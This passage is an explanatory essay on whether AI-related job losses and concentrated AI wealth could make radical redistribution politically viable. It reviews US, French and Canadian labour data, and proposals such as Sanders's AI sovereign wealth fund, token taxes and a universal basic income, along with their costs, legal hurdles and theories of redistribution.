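# AI and populist economics: could the technology make radical redistribution politically viable?

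## The question and what AI has done to jobs and wealth so far

Many politicians, activists and leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies believe that AI will change which economic policies a democracy is willing to adopt. In the simplest version of this claim, AI takes people's jobs and enriches a few owners, voters become angry, and ideas that parties once dismissed become law. These include a guaranteed income (a promise that no one's income falls below a set floor), a wealth tax and public ownership of AI companies. Whether such policies could be adopted and last is a separate question from whether they are wise, but the two are related because voters tend to turn against programs that work badly.

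### Populism, radical proposals and viability

Populism is politics that sets a wronged people against a self-serving elite. Both left-wing and right-wing populists can cast the owners of AI companies as that elite. Left-wing populists can then demand redistribution, meaning that the state moves income or wealth from some people to others through taxes, transfers or ownership. Right-wing populists can instead demand a halt to data centers or fewer foreign workers, neither of which involves redistribution.

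A radical proposal is a policy that mainstream parties treated as outside serious debate until recently. Whether a policy is radical therefore depends on the country and the time. A wealth tax is ordinary in Switzerland, where cantons have taxed personal wealth for generations, but the US federal government has never levied an annual one.

The political viability of a proposal is how far it gets along five steps:

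1. Mainstream politicians debate it seriously.
2. A majority supports it in polls.
3. A governing party backs it.
4. Legislators or voters enact it.
5. It survives the courts and attempts at repeal.

France's wealth tax shows why the last step belongs on the list. François Mitterrand's Socialists campaigned for one, won power in 1981 and introduced it the next year. A conservative government abolished it later that decade, the Socialists brought it back, and in 2018 Emmanuel Macron's government replaced it with a narrower tax on real estate. When the yellow-vest protests broke out that autumn, pollsters found that the public still supported the old tax, with large majorities in favor of restoring it.

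### A claim with five links

The simple version of the argument depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. AI has to disrupt jobs or concentrate wealth enough for people to notice. Those people have to blame AI or its owners rather than immigrants, trade, the government or bad luck. They have to want redistribution rather than a ban or retraining. Enough of them have to join with enough allies to form a coalition that can win, and that coalition has to pass a law that lasts.

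If each of these five links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 17 percent of the time. The 70 percent is only illustrative, and a severe enough shock would presumably raise the odds at every later link. Still, the calculation shows how each link can be plausible while the whole chain is unlikely.

Disruption comes first, and it is the link with the most data.

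### What has happened to American jobs

At the end of 2026, US job growth is weak, but unemployment is low by historical standards. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The bureau also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point, to 4.0 percent.

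Both things can be true because the bureau asks employers about jobs and households about unemployment, and because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. As Rainey notes, the workforce shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. AI could have contributed to that decline without raising the unemployment rate, but retirements and lower immigration also shrink a workforce. The November job losses are weak evidence of AI's effect because they included 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 13,000 in transportation and warehousing, where language models do little of the work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker had a reason for discontent apart from AI.

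The most direct count of jobs lost to AI comes from Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, who found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges of all kinds in an ordinary month.

The count can be too low or too high. It covers only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes, unposted vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. It also relies on companies' stated reasons, and the French finance ministry's DG Trésor said in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that firms sometimes use AI as cover for layoffs they have other reasons to make. The same paper concluded that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect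 on employment.

Monthly figures support the suspicion that announcements of AI job cuts depend on more than the technology. In May 2026 employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts, about 40 percent of the month's total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Lichtenberg reports. In October they cited it for 1,265. AI had not become less capable over the summer, so the 97 percent drop probably occurred because employers had become less inclined to cite AI or had finished their big restructurings.

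Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that the money that used to pay for the job is going to AI, whether or not AI is doing the work. The distinction may hardly matter politically, because someone laid off to help fund a data center has about as good a reason to resent AI as someone whose tasks a model took over.

Goldman has also modeled the effect instead of counting announcements. As of June, it estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Meanwhile, Dong and Briggs estimate that construction employment tied to data centers has run 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. Announced layoffs can't simply be subtracted from that figure, because it measures a deviation from a trend and the construction work ends when the building is finished. For now, there is no visible mass unemployment caused by AI, and electricians are in short supply.

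### The young workers nobody hired

Averages can hide a group that is doing badly, and the best-known study of AI and employment found one. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to automation, meaning how much of a job's work a language model could do.

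They found no sign of widespread displacement in the workforce as a whole. Employment in their sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, has fallen about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). This shortfall, the study's headline figure, was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people; the number leaving changed little, and base pay has hardly adjusted. The losses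 are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it more as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and decline to say how much of this AI caused. Two of their findings suggest it played a part: the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) also cites other studies that found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain. But *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2026) own summary of the paper, reports that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller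 gap than ADP's records do. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring show a gap in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up. ADP's sample also leans toward large firms and toward occupations with high exposure.

*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found something similar with quite different data. It combined administrative records of hires and departures with the central bank's survey of how firms use AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

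Departures fell as well, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations against 6 percent in the least. Young people who already had permanent jobs were keeping them, so Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Turnover had fallen more than employment, which is bad for people looking for jobs but good for those who already have them. The researchers had a language model judge which tasks AI can perform, so their measure of exposure is a prediction of what AI could do in each occupation rather than a record of what employers have actually handed over to it.

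Canada is the main counterexample. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They warned that they could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and the trade dispute with the United States. A second Statistics Canada study, published in November, found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada sees no broad change in the labor market,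 but its analysis suggests that jobs in the most exposed occupations may be harder to get than they were in 2019.

The Canadian result would be expected if employers were simply cautious and beginners were affected most. That explanation fits the American numbers less well, because young people in less exposed occupations gained jobs there. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the American gap, but it is unclear how much.

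Whatever its cause, this disruption is an odd basis for a political movement. When a factory closes, people know when and where it happened and who lost their jobs, but a graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing can't tell whether AI absorbed any of those jobs. Older workers who are displaced at least know they have lost a job, and there are signs that they suffer more from it. Goldman's research on displaced workers, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, found the largest effect among people aged 35 and over, with job searches running about five weeks longer.

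### Who owns the gains

The evidence on wealth is much clearer than the evidence on jobs. American share ownership is extremely concentrated. In 2025, the richest 1 percent of households held about half of all corporate shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, a quarterly estimate of who owns what. The richest 10 percent held close to nine-tenths, and the bottom half held about 1 percent.

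These figures leave out shares in workplace pension accounts, which are spread more widely. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58 percent of families owned some stock, directly or through a fund or retirement account. This is awkward for politicians because a small minority gets nearly all the gains from a boom in AI shares, but most families gain a little and may dislike the idea of a tax on shares.

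The richest tenth held about as large a share before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not create the pattern. But it has greatly increased the value of what some of them own. Investors valued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026, when Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, when its employees sold some of their shares. Ordinary investors could not buy stock in either company at the time. These figures go out of date within months, and the revenue figure is best treated as a minimum for late 2026.

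Companies worldwide will put more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital investment in 2026, according to Goldman figures cited by Lichtenberg. Annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Much of that money has yet to earn a return, so some of the new wealth could disappear if returns are lower than expected.

Job losses and growing fortunes need not occur together, and different proposals respond to each. The case for a guaranteed income rests mostly on people losing work, while a campaign for a wealth tax can rest on the fortunes alone, even when unemployment is only 4 percent.

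### Why fear may arrive before the layoffs

Politics may also shift before the job losses arrive, because the forecasts are public and some are very large. In June, PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reported that Goldman had raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace to over 9 percent, or about 15 million. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Briggs has since found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If he is right, a calm labor market during an expansion is weak reassurance, and the layoffs could come abruptly in the next recession.

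In a 2025 survey that DG Trésor cites, 62 percent of French people said that AI puts jobs at risk, although researchers have not found an effect on total employment there. French firms also expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais, who report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. In the United States, a quarter of business establishments use AI, and another 28 percent expect to within six months. Some researchers nonetheless think the effects will spread slowly, because organizations change slowly.

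Expected job losses could even unite a coalition better than actual ones. If one worker in 11 will be laid off, to use Goldman's figure, and nobody knows which one, all 11 have some reason to want a safety net, much as homeowners want fire insurance before a fire. After the layoffs, ten of them know that they kept their jobs and that a new program would mostly tax them to pay the eleventh. Support for a guaranteed income might therefore peak before workers know who will lose their jobs. People who still have jobs also have more bargaining power, since they can strike, donate and pay union dues.

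There are also reasons to doubt this. Workers who still have jobs may well prefer that the government slow the technology down to protect their salaries, rather than promise them checks later. White-collar workers who are confident in their skills may assume that other people will be the ones laid off. And if the predicted layoffs keep failing to appear, politicians who campaigned on them will look foolish, and voters will take the next warning less seriously.

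### What large-scale displacement would look like

There is no agreed threshold for large-scale displacement. A sensible one would require employment in exposed occupations to be falling for workers of all ages, and the losses to be big enough to raise national unemployment by several percentage points for more than a year. For comparison, the US unemployment rate rose from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, during and after the Great Recession. Much smaller losses could still matter a great deal in one city or profession while barely changing the national unemployment rate.

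The data fail the first test because employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in the ADP sample has grown since 2022, though slowly. They fail the second by a wide margin. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of 6.9 million unemployed Americans in November and an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent. These imply a labor force of about 172 million, so one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. If all 208,000 workers in Goldman's count were still out of a job, they would account for roughly an eighth of a point. The drag that Goldman models, 11,000 jobs a month, would take 13 years to add one point, assuming that nobody affected found other work. Goldman's 15 million would be close to nine points if they all lost their jobs at once and stayed unemployed, but that is an extreme assumption because most displaced workers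 eventually find other work. A rise on the scale of the Great Recession would require about 8.6 million more people to be out of work, some 40 times the number of layoffs that companies have so far blamed on AI.

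## The proposals and what they would pay

During 2026, politicians and AI companies responded to the possibility of mass unemployment by proposing public ownership of AI companies, taxes on AI use, investment accounts for every citizen and a basic income. Some of the taxes would raise less than $10 a year per American, while a universal basic income (UBI, a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test) of $1,000 a month would cost more than half of federal revenue.

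### Half of every large AI company

The most radical American proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont. In June 2026 he published the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill to give the public a 50% stake in every large AI company. It would tax any company whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. Those businesses include data centers, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Chipmakers and cloud providers would therefore owe the tax along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

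The threshold is based on sales, not profits, so a company above it owes the full amount even if it is losing money. There is also no phase-in, so a startup with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half the company.

Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so the government would also get half of the special shares with extra votes that some technology founders use to keep control. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company would owe more whenever it issued new shares. For each share it gave an employee, it would have to give the government another.

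Many of these companies also have businesses unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's store and Alphabet's search advertising. The bill would give them 90 days to split off their AI businesses completely, with no shared directors, loans or joint ventures, so that the public would own half of the AI business and none of the rest. By comparison, AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. Companies that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60 percent, and those that moved their headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if their managers stayed in the United States.

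A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the government's votes. The president would nominate the members for five-year terms from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in an AI company. The commission would also send representatives to company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. These goals do not include earning a good return. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a shareholder majority, but it could not pass anything if all the other shareholders opposed it.

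The bill is meant in large part to let the commission block company decisions. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders argued that Americans must be able to slow AI down. That goal conflicts with the payments, because a commission that stopped companies from selling job-replacing software would also reduce the value of the fund. The bill could also reduce competition. It forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate rival companies, but the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government representative has the same instructions.

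The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. Congress would still have to vote to appropriate the money, and it could spend some or all of it on health care, education or housing instead of checks. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the clause only bars payouts that "require" a sale, which arguably leaves the commission free to sell by choice.

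Some of this has precedents in existing policy. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, and the Trump administration has acquired government stakes in steel, rare-earth and chip companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes the bill as a "supercharged version" of ideas already under discussion in that administration. The compulsory transfer of equity and the size of the stake are new. In Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. He also doubts that a government can regulate, investigate and buy from companies fairly while owning part of them.

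Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for a public share in language models, but a much weaker one for chips and data centers, which the bill taxes at the same rate.

### Gentler forms of public ownership

Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund (a fund of shares or other assets that the state holds for its citizens). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates its paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", to April 6. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together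 where the money would come from.

The same paper suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week, according to The Decoder. It gives no size for the fund, so nobody can calculate what the fund would pay. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Gardels quotes a more specific proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to charge companies above a certain valuation 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. The public would gain shares more slowly than under Sanders's plan but might not end up with a smaller stake. If the fund kept every share it received, the public would own half of each company after about 27 years. The plans also differ in whether the public would get control along with the money.

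Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor on a large scale, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. For that case he suggests a UBI, financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, or else universal capital accounts. Until then he prefers measures that keep people in work, such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs.

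The accompanying policy framework from Anthropic (2026) ties each response to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it recommends investment accounts for everyone, financed partly with shares in AI companies. At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and make monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's announcement of the framework, says the government would turn to options such as a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. US unemployment is 4 percent, far below the level at which Anthropic would consider a basic income.

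Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's commitment to an AI wealth fund by listing the company among the industry leaders who support one. Anthropic published the idea in a collection of policy options that it said don't necessarily represent its own positions.

Investment accounts are a form of universal basic capital, which means giving everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, in place of or alongside cash. A 2025 tax law already does this on a small scale by putting $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to adults, starting with young people entering the workforce and workers in occupations exposed to AI. It concedes that they would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. At a 5 percent annual return after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years.

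California's governor, Gavin Newsom, adopted the phrase in May, but he signed only an order for studies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) announced that the state would explore "universal basic capital concepts." The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) doesn't contain those words. It directs agencies to review severance pay, including pay in stock, and to look for ways to support employee-owned companies. It also requests options that include making AI companies give up part of their revenue, but that money would support beneficial uses of AI rather than households. The order pays nobody, but it is evidence that the governor of the largest state takes the idea seriously, which is only the first of the five steps to political viability.

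### Taxes and payments that rise with job losses

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would pay Americans only if AI did serious damage to employment. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists the possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling wages in affected industries, or rapid productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, retraining and oversight of AI. He does not say how large the payments would be.

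Automatic triggers would spare Congress from acting in a crisis, but they are hard to write well. Retirements and lower immigration also shrink the workforce, so a badly written trigger could start the payments for reasons unrelated to AI. With a stricter trigger, payments might not start even if thousands of graduates couldn't find a first job.

Part of the funding would come from warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and the government holds warrants to buy them at $300. Each warrant would be worth $200 if the share price reached $500, but nothing if it reached only $250. The government would therefore collect only if AI companies became far more valuable, which is when Bores expects the payments to be most needed. The federal government has taken warrants before, from banks in exchange for rescue money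 in 2008 and from airlines in 2020.

Bores would also tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and that companies use to bill customers. He described this to Axios as a "modest tax on AI consumption" (*Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

House Democrats proposed specific rates for a token tax in August. As Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, large AI companies would owe 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5 percent and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. The tax would pay for jobs in construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the bill, prefers jobs to a basic income because, as he wrote in The American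 Prospect, he thinks most Americans want to work.

Casar also argues that the tax code rewards automation, even when software is no cheaper than a worker, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on the software that replaces workers. Several people in the technology industry agree. Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and Bill Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, would leave AI itself untaxed. According to Fortune (2026), he would tax capital gains like wages and use the proceeds to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax.

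Robots and tokens are both awkward to tax. No clear line separates a robot from an ordinary machine, and South Korea's 2017 "robot tax" was a cut in a tax break for automation. Tokens are easier to count, but their price has fallen quickly, and a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers pays nobody for the tokens. Electricity use is harder to hide, and Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed charging data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters, and her bill would spend the money on purposes such as affordable housing and public lands.

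Britain has come closest to a government endorsement of a basic income. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the UK investment minister, told the Financial Times that workers in industries disrupted by AI might need "some sort of" universal basic income (UBI) and a way to retrain throughout their lives. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was weighing the idea, but The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI* notes that a UBI is not official policy, so Stockwood was speaking for himself. A payment limited to workers in certain industries would also not be universal. Paying £500 a month to all of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would cost about £330 billion a year, around a quarter of all public spending.

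### What the sums come to

The calculations below use a US population of about 342 million, including about 268 million adults. Sanders estimates that a half stake in the companies he would tax is worth $7 trillion, so the calculations value those companies at $14 trillion. For OpenAI, they use the $852 billion valuation in Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence*, which dates from the spring. Valuations in this industry change quickly, and every figure based on them changes in proportion.

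| Proposal or example | Calculation | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, full payout | 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion a year | $1,020 a year |
| Sanders's fund, if companies pay a 1% dividend | 1% of $7 trillion | $70 billion a year | $205 a year |
| Altman's levy, applied to the same companies | 2.5% of $14 trillion | $350 billion a year, in shares | $1,020 a year, in shares |
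| UBI of $1,000 a month for adults | $12,000 × 268 million | $3.2 trillion a year | $12,000 a year per adult |
| A 5% stake in OpenAI | 5% of $852 billion | $43 billion, once | $125, once |
| 3% tax on AI revenue | 3% of each $100 billion | $3 billion a year | $9 a year |
| Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent × 176 billion kWh | $1.76 billion a year | $5 a year |

Sanders's plan would pay each person about $1,000 a year, contrary to the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). A person could almost live on the monthly payment, while the annual one would be a useful bonus worth less than a week's pay for the median full-time American worker. It would mean more to a family of four, which would get about $4,000 a year because children count too.

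Even taking half of the AI industry would therefore cover only about a ninth of the cost of a $1,000-a-month UBI. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need $64 trillion to finance the whole UBI, close to the value of the entire American stock market at the end of 2025. The 3 percent revenue tax would require about $11.7 trillion of AI revenue just to match Sanders's annual payment, more than a third of US GDP. Unless AI makes the economy far larger, a full UBI would need broad taxes that ordinary workers would also pay.

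The $3.2 trillion exaggerates how much money would change hands. If the government sends an engineer $12,000 and raises her taxes by $12,000, she is no better or worse off. A guaranteed income paid only to people below an income floor would cost far less, but the payments have to shrink as people earn more. If the government withdraws 50 cents for each extra dollar earned, low-paid workers in effect face an additional 50 percent tax. A universal payment requires a large, visible tax bill and a guaranteed income weakens the reward for taking a job, so neither is easy to campaign on.

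### Dividends from companies that lose money

Sanders's annual $1,000 payments also depend on dividends that companies don't pay now. He told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, Roll Call reported.

The public would own only half of each company, so private shareholders would get a dollar for every dollar that reached the fund. To deliver $350 billion to the public, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than the roughly $630 billion in dividends that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Profitable technology giants such as Microsoft and Alphabet have recently paid less than 1 percent of their market value in dividends each year, and at 1 percent the fund would yield $205 per person. The commission could push for bigger dividends, but the companies would then have to cut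 the investment that investors expect to make them valuable.

The fund could sell shares instead, if the law allows it. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, argues that the government could sell some regularly without diluting its influence over the companies. That seems too optimistic. If companies paid no dividends, a 5 percent payout would mean selling 5 percent of the fund's shares every year, regardless of the share price. After ten years, the public's stake and its share of the votes would have fallen from 50 percent to about 30 percent. The LPE Project also mentions borrowing against the shares, which would work well as long as their price kept rising.

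Share prices might fall as soon as Congress looked likely to pass the bill. The $7 trillion estimate uses current valuations, which reflect what investors will pay for companies run for profit. If government directors with other goals made the companies worth 30 percent less, the payment would start at about $715 rather than $1,020. Sanders's office points out that the companies would bear any losses rather than the federal government. That is true in that taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but households that relied on the payment would still lose income. Alaska's dividend, for example, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

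### Would the courts allow it?

Opponents would challenge a federal tax on shares in court immediately, and they could win even if the president and Congress supported the tax. The main difficulty is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts income taxes from this rule, and the rule does not cover excise taxes, which fall on activities or transactions.

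If the courts decided that Sanders's tax was a direct tax on property, it would have to be divided among the states by population, which would make it unworkable. West Virginia has about half a percent of the American population, so its share of a $7 trillion tax would be about $36 billion, but it has hardly any AI companies to pay it.

This is why the bill is written as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity." That approach has some precedent. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though Congress measured it by their income. But judges look at what a tax does as well as what Congress calls it. Once a company's AI sales pass $200 million, the amount it owes depends on its shares and not on how much AI business it does, so the tax looks a lot like a tax on property.

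The most recent major case, *Moore v. United States* (2024), gives Sanders little support. The court upheld a one-time tax on the undistributed foreign profits of American-owned companies, but the majority said it was not ruling on wealth taxes. Four of the nine justices signed opinions suggesting that Congress can tax a gain as income only after someone has received it. The apportionment rule binds only the federal government, so state measures such as California's billionaire tax don't face this obstacle.

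Companies would also argue that the government was taking their property, which the Fifth Amendment allows only with compensation. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but taxpayers normally owe money, and this bill requires voting shares. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. Defenders of the bill could answer that companies would issue new shares and nobody would have to surrender an old one, though that distinction might not matter to an investor whose stake had been cut in half. If the courts found a taking, the government would owe roughly what the shares were worth, and the public would gain nothing.

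The president could remove the commission's members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way. If the president could fire them at will, the White House would control half the votes in every large AI company, which may not appeal to senators of either party.

A more modest bill could avoid most of these problems by letting companies pay in cash, or by having the government take shares only in exchange for something companies want, such as subsidies or access to public land. The token and revenue taxes are much closer to ordinary excises. The proposals that would transfer the most wealth are therefore also the most likely to be struck down in court.

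### Paying people or changing what companies do

Some economists object that a basic income would treat the consequences of automation without slowing it. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue this in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper about companies that compete for the same customers. A company that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, but the loss from the worker's reduced spending is spread across every company the worker used to buy from.

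For example, in a hypothetical economy of 20 identical companies, replacing a worker saves one company $30,000 a year and reduces the worker's spending by $40,000. The companies as a group lose $10,000, but the one that automates bears only a twentieth of the lost sales, or $2,000, and comes out $28,000 ahead. Every company faces the same choice, so they all automate and end up worse off.

A UBI raises sales by the same amount whether or not a particular company automates, so it doesn't change the company's decision. A tax on automation can change it, but in this example the tax would have to exceed $28,000 a year, which is what the company gains by replacing the worker. The taxes currently proposed are far smaller. If the company spent $10,000 a year on AI to do the worker's job, a 2 percent token tax would add $200. Casar's bill might raise money for public jobs, but at its starting rates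 it would save very few private ones.

Falk and Tsoukalas say the trap appears if AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. If laid-off workers soon find similar jobs, their spending recovers and the problem mostly goes away. The trap is worse in markets with more competitors, since a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales caused by its layoffs. Their argument is about how much companies automate, not whether a basic income helps its recipients. The money would help someone who can't pay the rent even if employers automated just as much.

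### Cash, capital or services

Governments can share the gains from AI as cash, as ownership, or as services and public jobs. Cash is the quickest option and the easiest to understand. It also reaches people whom existing programs miss. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so it excludes graduates who were never hired, the group with the clearest signs of harm so far. A UBI would cover them automatically, but it is very expensive because most of the money goes to people who haven't lost anything.

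Capital has the less obvious advantage of rising in value when AI companies do well. If AI replaces a lot of labor and makes its owners very rich, a public stake grows just as wages come under pressure. If AI disappoints, the stake is worth little, but fewer people should need it. This protection is imperfect because AI could destroy many jobs while competition keeps software cheap and profits low, leaving a wealth fund with nothing to distribute. Ownership also takes years to build up. A later government would probably find it harder to confiscate individuals' accounts than to cut a payment, but people who can withdraw the money early may have none left when they need it.

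Services and public jobs can target help at people who lack something specific. In the United States, for example, many people get health insurance through an employer and can lose it along with their job. Employer insurance for a family cost about $27,000 in 2025, which no plausible dividend would cover. Public jobs offer a wage and something to do, but a laid-off accountant may not want to work in elder care or be good at it. The government would also have to create these jobs quickly, and in very large numbers if unemployment reached the levels that the bill's sponsors fear.

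## Theories of when economic disruption leads to redistribution

For a government to redistribute money, a majority has to want it or a powerful minority has to give in, and scholars disagree about when either happens. Some expect redistribution to follow rising inequality almost automatically. Others think it takes a world war, a threat of revolt or widespread fear of unemployment. Several recent writers worry that AI will leave ordinary people with no power to demand anything.

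### Voters who earn less than average

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) starts from the fact that most people earn less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull it up. In their model, the government takes the same share of everyone's earnings and gives everyone an equal payment. People with low earnings gain from this, and the less they earn, the higher the tax they want. The outcome depends on the median voter, the person in the middle of the income range, because the tax she prefers can win a majority against any higher or lower one.

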